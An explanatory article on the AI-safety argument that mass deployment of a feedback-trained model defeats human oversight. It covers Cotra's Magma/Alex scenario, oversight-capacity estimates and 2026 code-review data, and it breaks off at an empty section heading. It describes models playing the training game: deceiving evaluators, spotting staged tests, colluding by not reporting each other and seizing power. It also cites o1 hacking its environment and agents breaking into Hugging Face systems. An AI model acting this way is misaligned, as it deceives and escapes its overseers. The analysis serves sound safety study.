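# Mass deployment of a feedback-trained model as the point where human oversight fails

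## The 2022 scenario of a model trained on human feedback

The mass-deployment argument in AI safety holds that a company could keep control of an advanced AI model throughout its training and then lose control by deploying very large numbers of copies. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in detail in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures*. In her scenario, an imagined company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, largely on human judgements of its behaviour. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to automate scientific research, and the copies eventually try to seize power from the people who run them.

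Cotra thinks the story is very unlikely to come true exactly as she tells it. She uses it to argue that if three simplifying assumptions all hold, humanity is more likely than not to lose power to misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

### The three assumptions

- *Racing forward.* AI companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the point at which those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
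- *HFDT scales far.* HFDT, or human feedback on diverse tasks, is Cotra's name for training one large model on many kinds of task at once, with human judgement as the central source of reward. She assumes that larger models and harder tasks are enough to make this method produce a model that can advance science and technology on its own.
- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work seriously on making their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

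Cotra finds it plausible that HFDT scales far, though she does not defend that premise in the report. She does not claim to believe the other two. In her experience, conversations about AI takeover drift into arguments over whether people would heed warning signs, or would build such dangerous systems at all. Fixing the answers lets her ask what the training itself would produce if nobody took special measures. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky was to relax both assumptions in later posts.

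Cotra is not quite neutral about these assumptions. Many safety researchers hope that companies will push ahead until they reach a dangerous level of capability and then slow down. She is less optimistic. If enormously powerful systems are possible, she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for them, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there earlier. The least cautious developers would lead such a race, so racing might make the assumption of a naive safety effort true. Anyone turning her conditional claim into an overall probability therefore cannot treat the assumptions as independent and multiply their probabilities.

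Her overall estimate was much lower than the conditional one. In the comments under *Without specific countermeasures* on the forum LessWrong, she put her probability of doom from AI at about 25%. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, she said her estimate was still below its earlier peak. She gave two reasons: the public had reacted to new models more cautiously than she expected, and she now saw more that alignment research could do. Both reasons relate to the assumptions she had adopted without believing them.

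### How Magma trains Alex

Magma wants Alex to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer, from reading papers and writing code to calling collaborators and training other models. For simplicity, Cotra pretends that Alex receives an image of a computer screen and outputs a keystroke or a mouse movement. Alex is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training algorithm, gradient descent, changes those numbers slightly after each of many examples so that the network would have done a little better on that example.

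Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. Crude statistics are not enough to make a model very accurate across many kinds of text, and it cannot memorise everything, so on Cotra's account it is pushed to learn more general regularities, such as how causes lead to effects and how people tend to react. Magma then trains Alex to imitate people by predicting, from a series of screens, the action a person would have taken next. The data might come from screen recordings and key logs on Magma employees' laptops. After this stage, Alex does roughly the sort of thing people do on computers.

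What turns it into a capable scientist is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives scores and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Cotra divides this training into episodes and each episode into timesteps. At every timestep Alex gets an observation, takes an action, and sometimes gets a reward. In the usual notation, let r(k) be the reward at timestep k, T the last timestep of the episode, and γ a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At timestep t the training pushes Alex to maximise

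R(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

Cotra uses "reward" for this whole sum. It stops at the end of the episode, but an episode can be long. In the report's *Appendices* she imagines one lasting many millions of timesteps, in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon, tests hypotheses about it and writes up the findings. The training therefore directly rewards planning over long stretches.

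The tasks and the ways of scoring them vary widely. Alex might earn reward for solving a mathematics puzzle quickly and correctly, or for writing code that runs efficiently, has few bugs and looks well made to reviewers. Its reward for business advice might depend on both how sensible the advice sounds and the results when people follow it. In some games, the trainers might give Alex a chance to cheat, seemingly unseen, and score a win by cheating far below an honest loss.

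Human judgement is central to training in this scenario, but it isn't the only signal. Trainers may simply use a game's score or whether code compiles, much as a manager may rely on sales figures to judge an employee. Cotra concentrates on human feedback because its safety is more disputed. In 2022, many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards carry a high risk of misalignment, but they were mostly optimistic about human feedback. Cotra thinks human feedback is an improvement but still highly dangerous in its default form.

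Magma uses the same training process for its safety work. The trainers reward ethical and helpful behaviour and penalise harm and deceit. If Alex gives deceptive answers to some kind of question, researchers add more questions of that kind to the training, or tell evaluators to penalise deception more heavily. They then retrain Alex and test it on cases they had held back. Cotra calls the aim *behavioural safety*, meaning that Alex behaves acceptably in every situation it meets, as far as its designers can tell. She expects the method to achieve this, so that no test Magma can devise shows Alex behaving badly.

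By 2022, companies had already used prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback to train leading models. Cotra calls Alex's training recipe "baseline" HFDT because it uses these existing techniques. Alex differs from those models in the scale of its training and in the range and difficulty of its tasks. Cotra excludes methods that had not yet worked on leading systems, such as feedback on a model's internal computation, or AI assistance that reliably lets human supervisors keep up with the model they supervise. Her conclusion does not extend to a company that has such methods.

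### Situational awareness and the training game

This kind of training also gives Alex a lot of information about its own position. Cotra calls the skills of using such information *situational awareness*. A system with these skills can make predictions about itself as distinct from the rest of the world, and can understand what forces shaped it, who has power over it and how its actions affect those people. Situational awareness comes in degrees. A background character in a video game has none. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could produce the statement that OpenAI had trained it, but could not consistently predict text about its own design. Dogs do better in some respects, since many have learned that stealing food is safer when nobody is watching. Cotra expects Alex to go beyond a schoolchild's understanding of how teachers mark and be more like a college student who knows exactly how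 a professor's politics affect essay grades.

Alex could develop situational awareness without any brilliant insight, because every human rating carries information about what raters like and overlook. Magma wants Alex to automate machine-learning research, so Alex has to learn how people design and train models like itself. Evaluators would probably also teach it explicitly that it is a machine-learning model, because that makes it a better assistant. Censoring all this information would destroy much of Alex's commercial value. Cotra adds in *Appendices* that the prediction and imitation stages might already give Alex strong situational awareness before reinforcement learning begins. This possibility weakens the hope that Alex would pick up lasting moral habits while still naive.

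Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, adopted the term "situational awareness" and tied the argument more closely to machine-learning research. They note that situational awareness can be tested behaviourally and is distinct from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. They also tested an early version of GPT-4 on hard questions about models' architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly, where earlier results had been inconclusive. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge, the argument requires a model to use such knowledge unprompted when choosing what to do, not just to answer direct questions about itself.

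Cotra's account of the lab centres on what Alex would do with such knowledge. *Playing the training game* means doing whatever earns the highest reward, including looking safe, and knowingly disregarding what the trainers intended when the two conflict. Her example is a version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If this Alex works out that the Earth goes round the Sun and an evaluator asks how the heavens are arranged, an honest answer earns a low score and Church doctrine earns a high one. The evaluators may sincerely reward what they believe to be true, but where they are wrong, they reward Alex for lying. Cotra would be very surprised if Magma's engineers held no comparable mistaken beliefs.

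The definition of playing the training game depends on the model's knowledge of its raters. Ngo and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw ended up between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. The policy had no representation of the raters and had hit on a position that scored well. A model playing the training game would get the same kind of undeserved reward by predicting what its raters will fail to see.

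An inequality captures the reason why Cotra expects training to favour this strategy. Let J(honest) be the expected reward of a model that is always straightforwardly honest and obedient, and J(game) that of a model that plays the training game. The game-playing model can behave honestly wherever honesty pays best, so

J(game) ≥ J(honest)

and the two are equal only if the training contains no situation in which the model could realise that deceit would pay more. Honesty can tie at best. Obvious safety measures change the situations, and with them the behaviour that earns most, but they leave the inequality standing. If Magma hires wiser evaluators, the best strategy is to act at all times as if the wisest people it could realistically employ were watching, and to play on whatever blind spots those people still have. If Magma stages temptations and punishes Alex for giving in, the best strategy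 is to work out which temptations are staged. Alex could be fairly sure about some of them. A security flaw that it can recognise only through knowledge no human has is unlikely to be a trap that humans set.

The inequality leaves out the effort of working out what evaluators want, and the mistakes a model might make in doing so. If honesty is simpler to learn through gradient descent than deceit, training might favor honesty when the difference in reward is small, and Cotra grants in *Appendices* that this is possible. She doubts that the difference would be small, because people have such large blind spots in how they give rewards. Her argument therefore depends on the size of the difference, which she does not measure. In 2022 she could name hardly any simple experiment that would change her view much, since the models of that time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play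 the training game at all. That obstacle has since shrunk. In a March 2025 revision, Ngo and colleagues added the case of OpenAI's model o1, which hacked its own virtual environment to get hidden information that it needed for a task. This case shows that a model can exploit its environment when it has the chance, but not whether training selects for doing so as a general strategy.

The claim also leaves open what Alex wants. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the comments on LessWrong, Turner asked Cotra why training should produce such an agent. He observed that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain directly yields very high reward, yet they do not do it to themselves. Cotra replied that she was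 agnostic about what Alex would value and that her claim was about behaviour. She argued that models with many different aims could all adopt the strategy of getting the most reward, and that gradient descent would favour the ones that did. If she is right, even a model that wanted to help people would have to flatter and mislead its evaluators to keep scoring well, and Magma could not tell it from the others by watching its behaviour in the lab.

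Cotra does not think this is very harmful while Alex stays in the lab. Employees, consultants and politicians tell white lies and add a little extra polish to the visible parts of their work all the time. She worries that Alex has learned some strategy other than plain honesty, and that Magma then deploys Alex outside the lab.

### From the lab to the outside world

During the lab phase Magma keeps Alex on its own servers, with downloaded copies of parts of the internet. In the deployment phase it connects a huge number of copies, hundreds of thousands or millions, to the real internet and gives them research to do. Cotra compares the two phases along roughly these lines:

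| | Lab phase | Deployment phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of reward | Good performance on training tasks; seeming friendly and trustworthy; telling evaluators what they want to hear | Good results, such as profits or discoveries; making results look good; coercing the people who give rewards, or editing the rewards directly |
| The model's strategy | Pass every safety test, and lie or manipulate where that raises reward | Carry on as before while gaining power, then attempt a takeover once it is likely to succeed |
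| What people can still do | Inspect its actions, change its training, shut it down or go back to an older version | Send instructions and reward broad results, while following less and less of the detail |

The move from the lab to deployment is a case of *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the situations a model trained on and those in which it later takes important actions. A standard example is an image classifier trained on clear, well-lit photographs that later has to classify dark or blurred ones. For Alex, deployment changes how much it can affect and how much of its behavior people can see. Alex has almost no opportunity to take control of its own rewards in the lab, but it may have one after deployment.

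Magma keeps training Alex after deployment, updating it according to how well the copies do their research, so deployment is when Alex begins to affect the outside world and learn from the results. Ngo and colleagues make the opposite assumption, also for simplicity: training ends before deployment, and they ask how the finished model generalises to new conditions. A finished model can go wrong because nobody is correcting it any more, whereas Magma can still correct Alex, and Cotra worries that those corrections will rest on an increasingly poor view of what the copies are doing.

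Cotra draws a clean line between the phases to simplify the scenario. She assumes that Magma's engineers can easily shut Alex down or revert it while it is in the lab. She considers it plausible that Alex could escape during training, and says that leaving this out makes her story understate the risk. She also assumes that Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run and releases it into a world where science and the economy still advance at about their 2022 pace.

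Her main expectation that year was that abilities would grow more slowly than in this scenario, that specialised models would divide the work between them, and that companies would train and improve large models continuously over many years, with no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. By the time AI could transform the world, the leading systems would have learned much of what they knew from the deployment of their predecessors. She used the simpler scenario partly because it makes the training game easier to explain and partly because she thought it possible. She gave more than a 5% chance that AI would be able to transform the world within ten years, and thought its development was most likely to follow this pattern if it came early. The scenario also let her argue about the risk of misaligned, power-seeking models with some machine-learning researchers on their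 own premises, since they found the scenario more probable than she did but put the risk much lower.

She believed the argument would broadly carry over to the slower, messier course of events, with one important possible exception. If other models almost as capable as Alex already existed, they might help supervise it better than people could. A commenter on LessWrong found the argument compelling overall but thought the deployment in the simple version was its least believable part, because executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended models that act on the real world.

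### The claim as a chain

Stripped of Magma and Alex, the claim about mass deployment has six links:

1. *Many copies.* A company trains one model and runs a very large number of copies of it.
2. *Faster research.* The copies do research much faster than people, and some of that research makes them more numerous and more capable.
3. *Failing checks.* The people in charge can no longer follow the work well enough to judge it step by step.
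4. *Cruder rewards.* They fall back on rewarding broad results, such as rising profits or the impression that people are better off.
5. *Takeover becomes worthwhile.* The copies' chance of success rises until an attempt to seize control promises them more than continued compliance.
6. *Withdrawal becomes too costly.* Shutting the copies down would mean giving up what they provide and leaving the field to competitors, so the company keeps them running even after warning signs.

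Cotra argues for the first five links at length. She covers the sixth only briefly, writing in a footnote that shutting Alex down could be extremely costly under competitive pressure and remarking in passing that Magma might be unable to halt Alex's growing power even if it tried. Throughout, she describes a gradual fading of human understanding and control. Control here includes people's ability to understand what AI systems do, to correct it and to stop it, and people can lose one of these abilities without losing the others. Dependence, the state in which withdrawing the systems would cause greater losses than their operators are willing or able to bear, concerns only the ability to stop them, so a company could become dependent while its staff still understood the work perfectly well.

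## How one trained model becomes a workforce of copies

A company can load a trained model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, onto as many chips as it can get. A second copy of Alex needs only the computation to run it, while a new human scientist takes decades to raise and educate. By the end of the lab phase, Magma has a model that can work as a scientist, and the hardware used to train it can run an enormous number of copies.

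This is possible because models need so much practice. Models handle text in small pieces called tokens, each a little shorter than a word on average. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter, or weight. Training takes about six, because gradient descent also works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6·P·D operations, and the same computation would let the finished model process 3·D tokens. D is far more than any one worker could read in many lifetimes, so a company that divides 3·D tokens among copies can get a vast amount of work done. As Cotra puts it, training generally means running a model for a huge number of subjective years. The more computation the training took, the more copies the company can run straight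 afterwards.

### Counting the copies

Karnofsky worked through an example in 2022, in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that around 2036 a company builds the first system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

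copies for one year = 10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^8

This is about 320 million copies. Karnofsky rounds the total to 300 million years of running time. He notes that a workforce this size would be more than a thousand times as large as the staff of Intel or Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are adjusted from Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI might take. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of that report's central estimate. Changing that figure alone to the central estimate would cut the count to 32 million. He says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a higher count than his, but at a later date. The count also depends on his choice to count copies running for a year. If the training run lasted four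 months, the same chips could run about 950 million copies at once for four months.

A company that rents its chips would have to pay for them again to run the model, and if it had spent its whole budget on training, it could not run nearly this many copies at first. This would probably delay the workforce rather than prevent it, because investors who had funded a speculative training run would have much more reason to fund the use of a model that worked.

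Cotra's own figure for Alex is far lower, at "hundreds of thousands or millions" of copies. Her argument works with the lower figure, since even 100,000 capable researchers would outnumber the people now doing frontier AI research.

### What a copy costs to run

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they often do better the more they write. The cost of an answer can therefore rise many times over without any change to the weights, which makes it doubtful that a model's running cost is fixed, as Karnofsky assumes in his calculation. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If the first human-level model cost that much to run, its developer could afford far fewer copies than Karnofsky supposes.

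Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) allowed for this in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate written for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They calculate that the chips OpenAI used to run its models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day with GPT-5. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's message counts gives about 20 trillion. Their combined median is 19 trillion.

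To turn tokens into workers, Epoch AI used two yardsticks:

- *Human thinking speed.* A person who thinks at about 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by this number gives 80 million workers.
- *Tokens per finished task.* On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

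Combining the two gives a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Comparing the yardsticks shows roughly how much the objection matters. Counting the tokens GPT-5 spends on a task, instead of the tokens in a person's stream of thought, lowers the estimate by a factor of between 3 and 33 but still leaves millions of workers.

Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain performs. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, although the ratio between those figures is only about 70. With either ratio, the choice of method can change the answer more than any plausible error in the chip count.

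These digital workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, and Epoch AI does not claim that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees with them. Most of the computation in its estimate was serving customers, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw its products to put every digital worker on research.

The estimate also goes out of date quickly. It assumed that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, but Epoch AI later put the company's stock in 2025 at 1.7 million, up from 386,000 in 2024. If nothing else changed, using the 1.7 million figure would raise the estimate from 7 million workers to nearly 11 million. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of performance has also dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $230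 after one year and less than $20 after two.

A given level of performance gets cheaper over time, but the newest work remains expensive because users move on to harder tasks and better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. High running costs limit how many copies can work on the hardest problems, but OpenAI still uses copies heavily for research.

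### The speed of each copy

Cotra's argument relies on the copies' speed as well as their number. She expects each one to process information many times faster than a person, so that it could write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages in a few minutes. She bases this on a comparison between the brain and the A100, a leading AI chip in 2021.

An A100 chip performs about 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second and stores about 8 × 10^10 bytes. For the brain, Cotra uses about 10^15 operations per second and 10^14 bytes, counting each synapse as one byte. By these figures, about ten A100s can match the brain's computation, but storing as much information takes about 1,000. Those 1,000 chips have roughly 100 times the brain's computing power, so they could use each parameter about 100 times as often per second as a brain uses each synapse.

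The brain figures are rough, and the comparison assumes a model with about as many parameters as a brain has synapses. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, which is hundreds of times fewer. Cotra's conclusion about reading and writing speed is still easy to accept, since existing models already read and write much faster than people. It is less clear that research would go a hundred times faster, because a copy that designs an experiment in seconds still has to wait for cells to grow or for a large training run to finish.

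Speed and number also draw on the same hardware. A copy that runs 100 times faster uses 100 times as many operations per second, so a company has to choose between many slow copies and fewer fast ones. This tradeoff largely accounts for the gap between Cotra's number and Karnofsky's. His 10^30 operations, spread over a year, come to about 3.2 × 10^22 per second. Cotra's group of 1,000 A100s performs 1.5 × 10^17 per second, so his total equals the output of about 210,000 such groups. With one very fast copy on each, the number of copies falls inside her range. Cotra does not say that she reached her figure this way, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, 200,000 fast copies and 320 million slow ones can amount to the same workforce.

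### How the copies produce more copies

In Cotra's scenario the first wave of copies matters mainly because its work pays for the next one. Let M be the money Magma spends on computation in a year, h the number of operations it gets per dollar, and c the number of operations that one copy uses in a year. The number of copies it can run is then

N = M × h ÷ c

Each of her three feedback loops changes one of these quantities.

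- *Better hardware* raises h. Copies of Alex design more efficient chips, and Magma can run more copies on the same hardware budget.
- *Reinvested revenue* raises M. Copies improve products and logistics, trade on markets or develop drugs, and Magma spends the profits on more chips. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions.
- *Better AI software* lowers c. Copies do machine-learning research on how to think more efficiently. The same research can also make each copy more capable, an effect that N leaves out.

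If each loop improved its quantity by a factor of two, Magma could run eight times as many copies. The loops would move at different speeds, because new chips need factories and power stations, and customers take time to pay. Software improvements could spread fastest, because Magma can apply a change to all the copies almost instantly.

Doubling a company's computation can also more than double its output. Epoch AI points out that the company can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which gets more work out of each operation. This assumes that the extra supply does not push down the price of the work.

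Cotra expects the loops together to produce decades of innovation in months. That depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of all the research effort so far doubles software efficiency r times. If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, the software loop slows down unless the other two loops keep adding hardware and revenue, which would have to grow fast to produce the acceleration Cotra expects.

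The copies also have to share chips with their own experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues against giving training hardware to digital researchers, because the company would then have nowhere to train the next model. Its very rough guess is that a laboratory will use 60% of its computation for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. Copies that do research would take computation from experiments, which are already the bottleneck. On this view, if a digital researcher's ideas were only as good as those of the best human researcher, the company should not run any copies as researchers.

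That conclusion goes too far, because much AI research consists of writing code, fixing failures and monitoring training runs, and a copy can save time on these tasks without having new ideas. But the objection does weaken the case for inferring the speed of research from the number of copies, because ten times as many researchers with the same number of chips for experiments would not make ten times as many discoveries.

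Work that the copies cannot speed up imposes a similar limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, refers to Amdahl's law, a result from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If copies did 80% of a project a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go only about 4.8 times faster. Adding more copies would barely help. To speed it up much more, the company would have to hand over to the copies more of the remaining 20%, which includes choosing problems and judging results.

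### What the copies share

Copies of one model start with the same weights, and so with the same dispositions. If training has taught Alex to play the training game, it has taught every copy to do so, and the workforce has no honest minority. Among a million human employees, some will be careless and some dishonest, but many will refuse to join in a fraud and a few will report it.

Shared weights also help Magma. What its researchers learn by testing one copy largely applies to the others, and they can correct a fault in every copy at once. Epoch AI adds that millions of copies could pool what they learn on the job and so gain knowledge much faster than people do. But testing one copy helps only if the tests can reveal the disposition that matters. In Cotra's scenario they can't, and shared weights then hurt Magma because the copies all have the same undetected disposition.

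The same uniformity affects ordinary mistakes. Suppose that a single reviewer misses a given kind of error with probability p, and that a second reviewer checks the same work. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same things. The chance that both miss the error is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, two independent reviewers both miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, and at a correlation of 1 they both miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Adding a thousand more reviewers with the same blind spot would not help either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) extends this concern to groups of different models.

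Copies behave differently in practice because they receive different instructions, see different files and usually choose their words with some randomness, so one copy can catch another's slip. But mistakes that come from the shared weights, such as a false belief or a habit of overlooking some kind of flaw, are likely to recur across copies. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic presents these bugs as mistakes that its human engineers had missed, so the test shows that Claude can find people's errors. It does not measure how well Claude finds its own, which matters because Claude now writes most of the company's code.

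Shared weights might also make it easier for the copies to act together. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate and asks what would follow, noting that they could use channels as ordinary as email. Copies of one model might need few messages, or none, to settle on a common plan, because each could predict fairly well what the others would do.

But copies with identical weights do not necessarily share a goal. A copy that cared only about its own reward would gain nothing from reward that went to another copy. Cotra also allows that copies could specialise through further training and so no longer be identical. Some proposed safety methods use conflicts of interest between copies by rewarding one for exposing another's lies and manipulation. Cotra thinks it would take significant caution to be sure that any of these methods worked. They could fail because copies might do better by not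 reporting each other, and copies with the same weights are well placed to reach that conclusion independently.

### How much research AI does in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using their models for much of the work in Cotra's software loop. The change has been more gradual than in her simplified story and closer to what she expected. She was not convinced, however, that a gradual speed-up would be much safer. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to measure and have an interest in the results.

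Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines and not their quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower.

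METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Self-reported figures can thus exaggerate what AI contributes or make the danger seem to begin only at full automation.

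Anthropic's tests show that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. One test asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, Claude agents studied how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours, and the computation cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

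Claude is less impressive at judging what to do next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

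In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4 Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of it at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that all the frontier AI companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees.

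The 26% figure, which Anthropic derived from Slack messages and other internal records, is less certain than it looks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may misjudge work that AI has produced. If the rating model misses the same errors as the model that did the work, the index could be wrong without anyone noticing. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators working inside the company access comparable to its employees', which might eventually provide an independent check.

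OpenAI measures working time instead. In mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each of eight hours' running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the human one. The ratio rose despite new restrictions on training, which followed a July break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. In an hour of running time, an agent may produce more than a person would in an hour, or nothing useful.

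OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

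Both companies therefore already have large workforces of copies, which do a growing share of the work of improving AI. The companies still depend on people to direct the research and check its results. At Anthropic, human review of code has become a bottleneck.

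## Why people stop being able to check the work

Cotra compares Magma's researchers checking on the copies to a person from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened from then until 2022. The film shows everything, but the viewer would soon be lost, because far more happens than one person can watch and new developments arrive before the viewer has understood the earlier ones they build on. Some scenes, such as engineers designing a microchip, would baffle the viewer even if the film were paused there for a week.

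Review can fail because there is too much output, because it comes too fast, or because it is too difficult to judge, and a company can have one of these problems without the others. Cotra's example of a decision that people could no longer assess is how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make in a given quarter. An ordinary manager could have answered that in 2022. It presumably becomes hard in her scenario because the answer depends on many other things that the copies of the model have just changed. Extra reviewers help with volume, and slowing the copies down helps with speed, but neither helps much if nobody can tell good work from bad. In all three cases, people mainly lose the ability to understand what the copies do, though they may still be able to stop them.

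### More work than people can read

Software companies already have the problem of volume. Programmers usually change shared code by submitting a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. They reached that target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

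The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

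If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that drew a written comment from a person rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. It seems that each reviewer did about as much careful reading as before, and that the extra pull requests went through with a person's approval but no comment, or with only an AI's approval.

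The company may have lost nothing by this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss incidents and slow damage to the code. The measures are also a poor guide to Cotra's worry in particular, because a count of reversals leaves out problems that nobody noticed. The evidence comes from a single company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

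Other evidence suggests that the strain on reviewers is common. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described fatigue and said colleagues skimmed or skipped reviews. Those who used AI reviewers did not report less trouble keeping up. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review code at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

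Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond an expert's understanding. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people write fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grows.

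The supply of competent reviewers may shrink too. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, all skills that reviewers need. A company that has AI write its code may find some years later that fewer of its staff can check it.

### What a sample can catch

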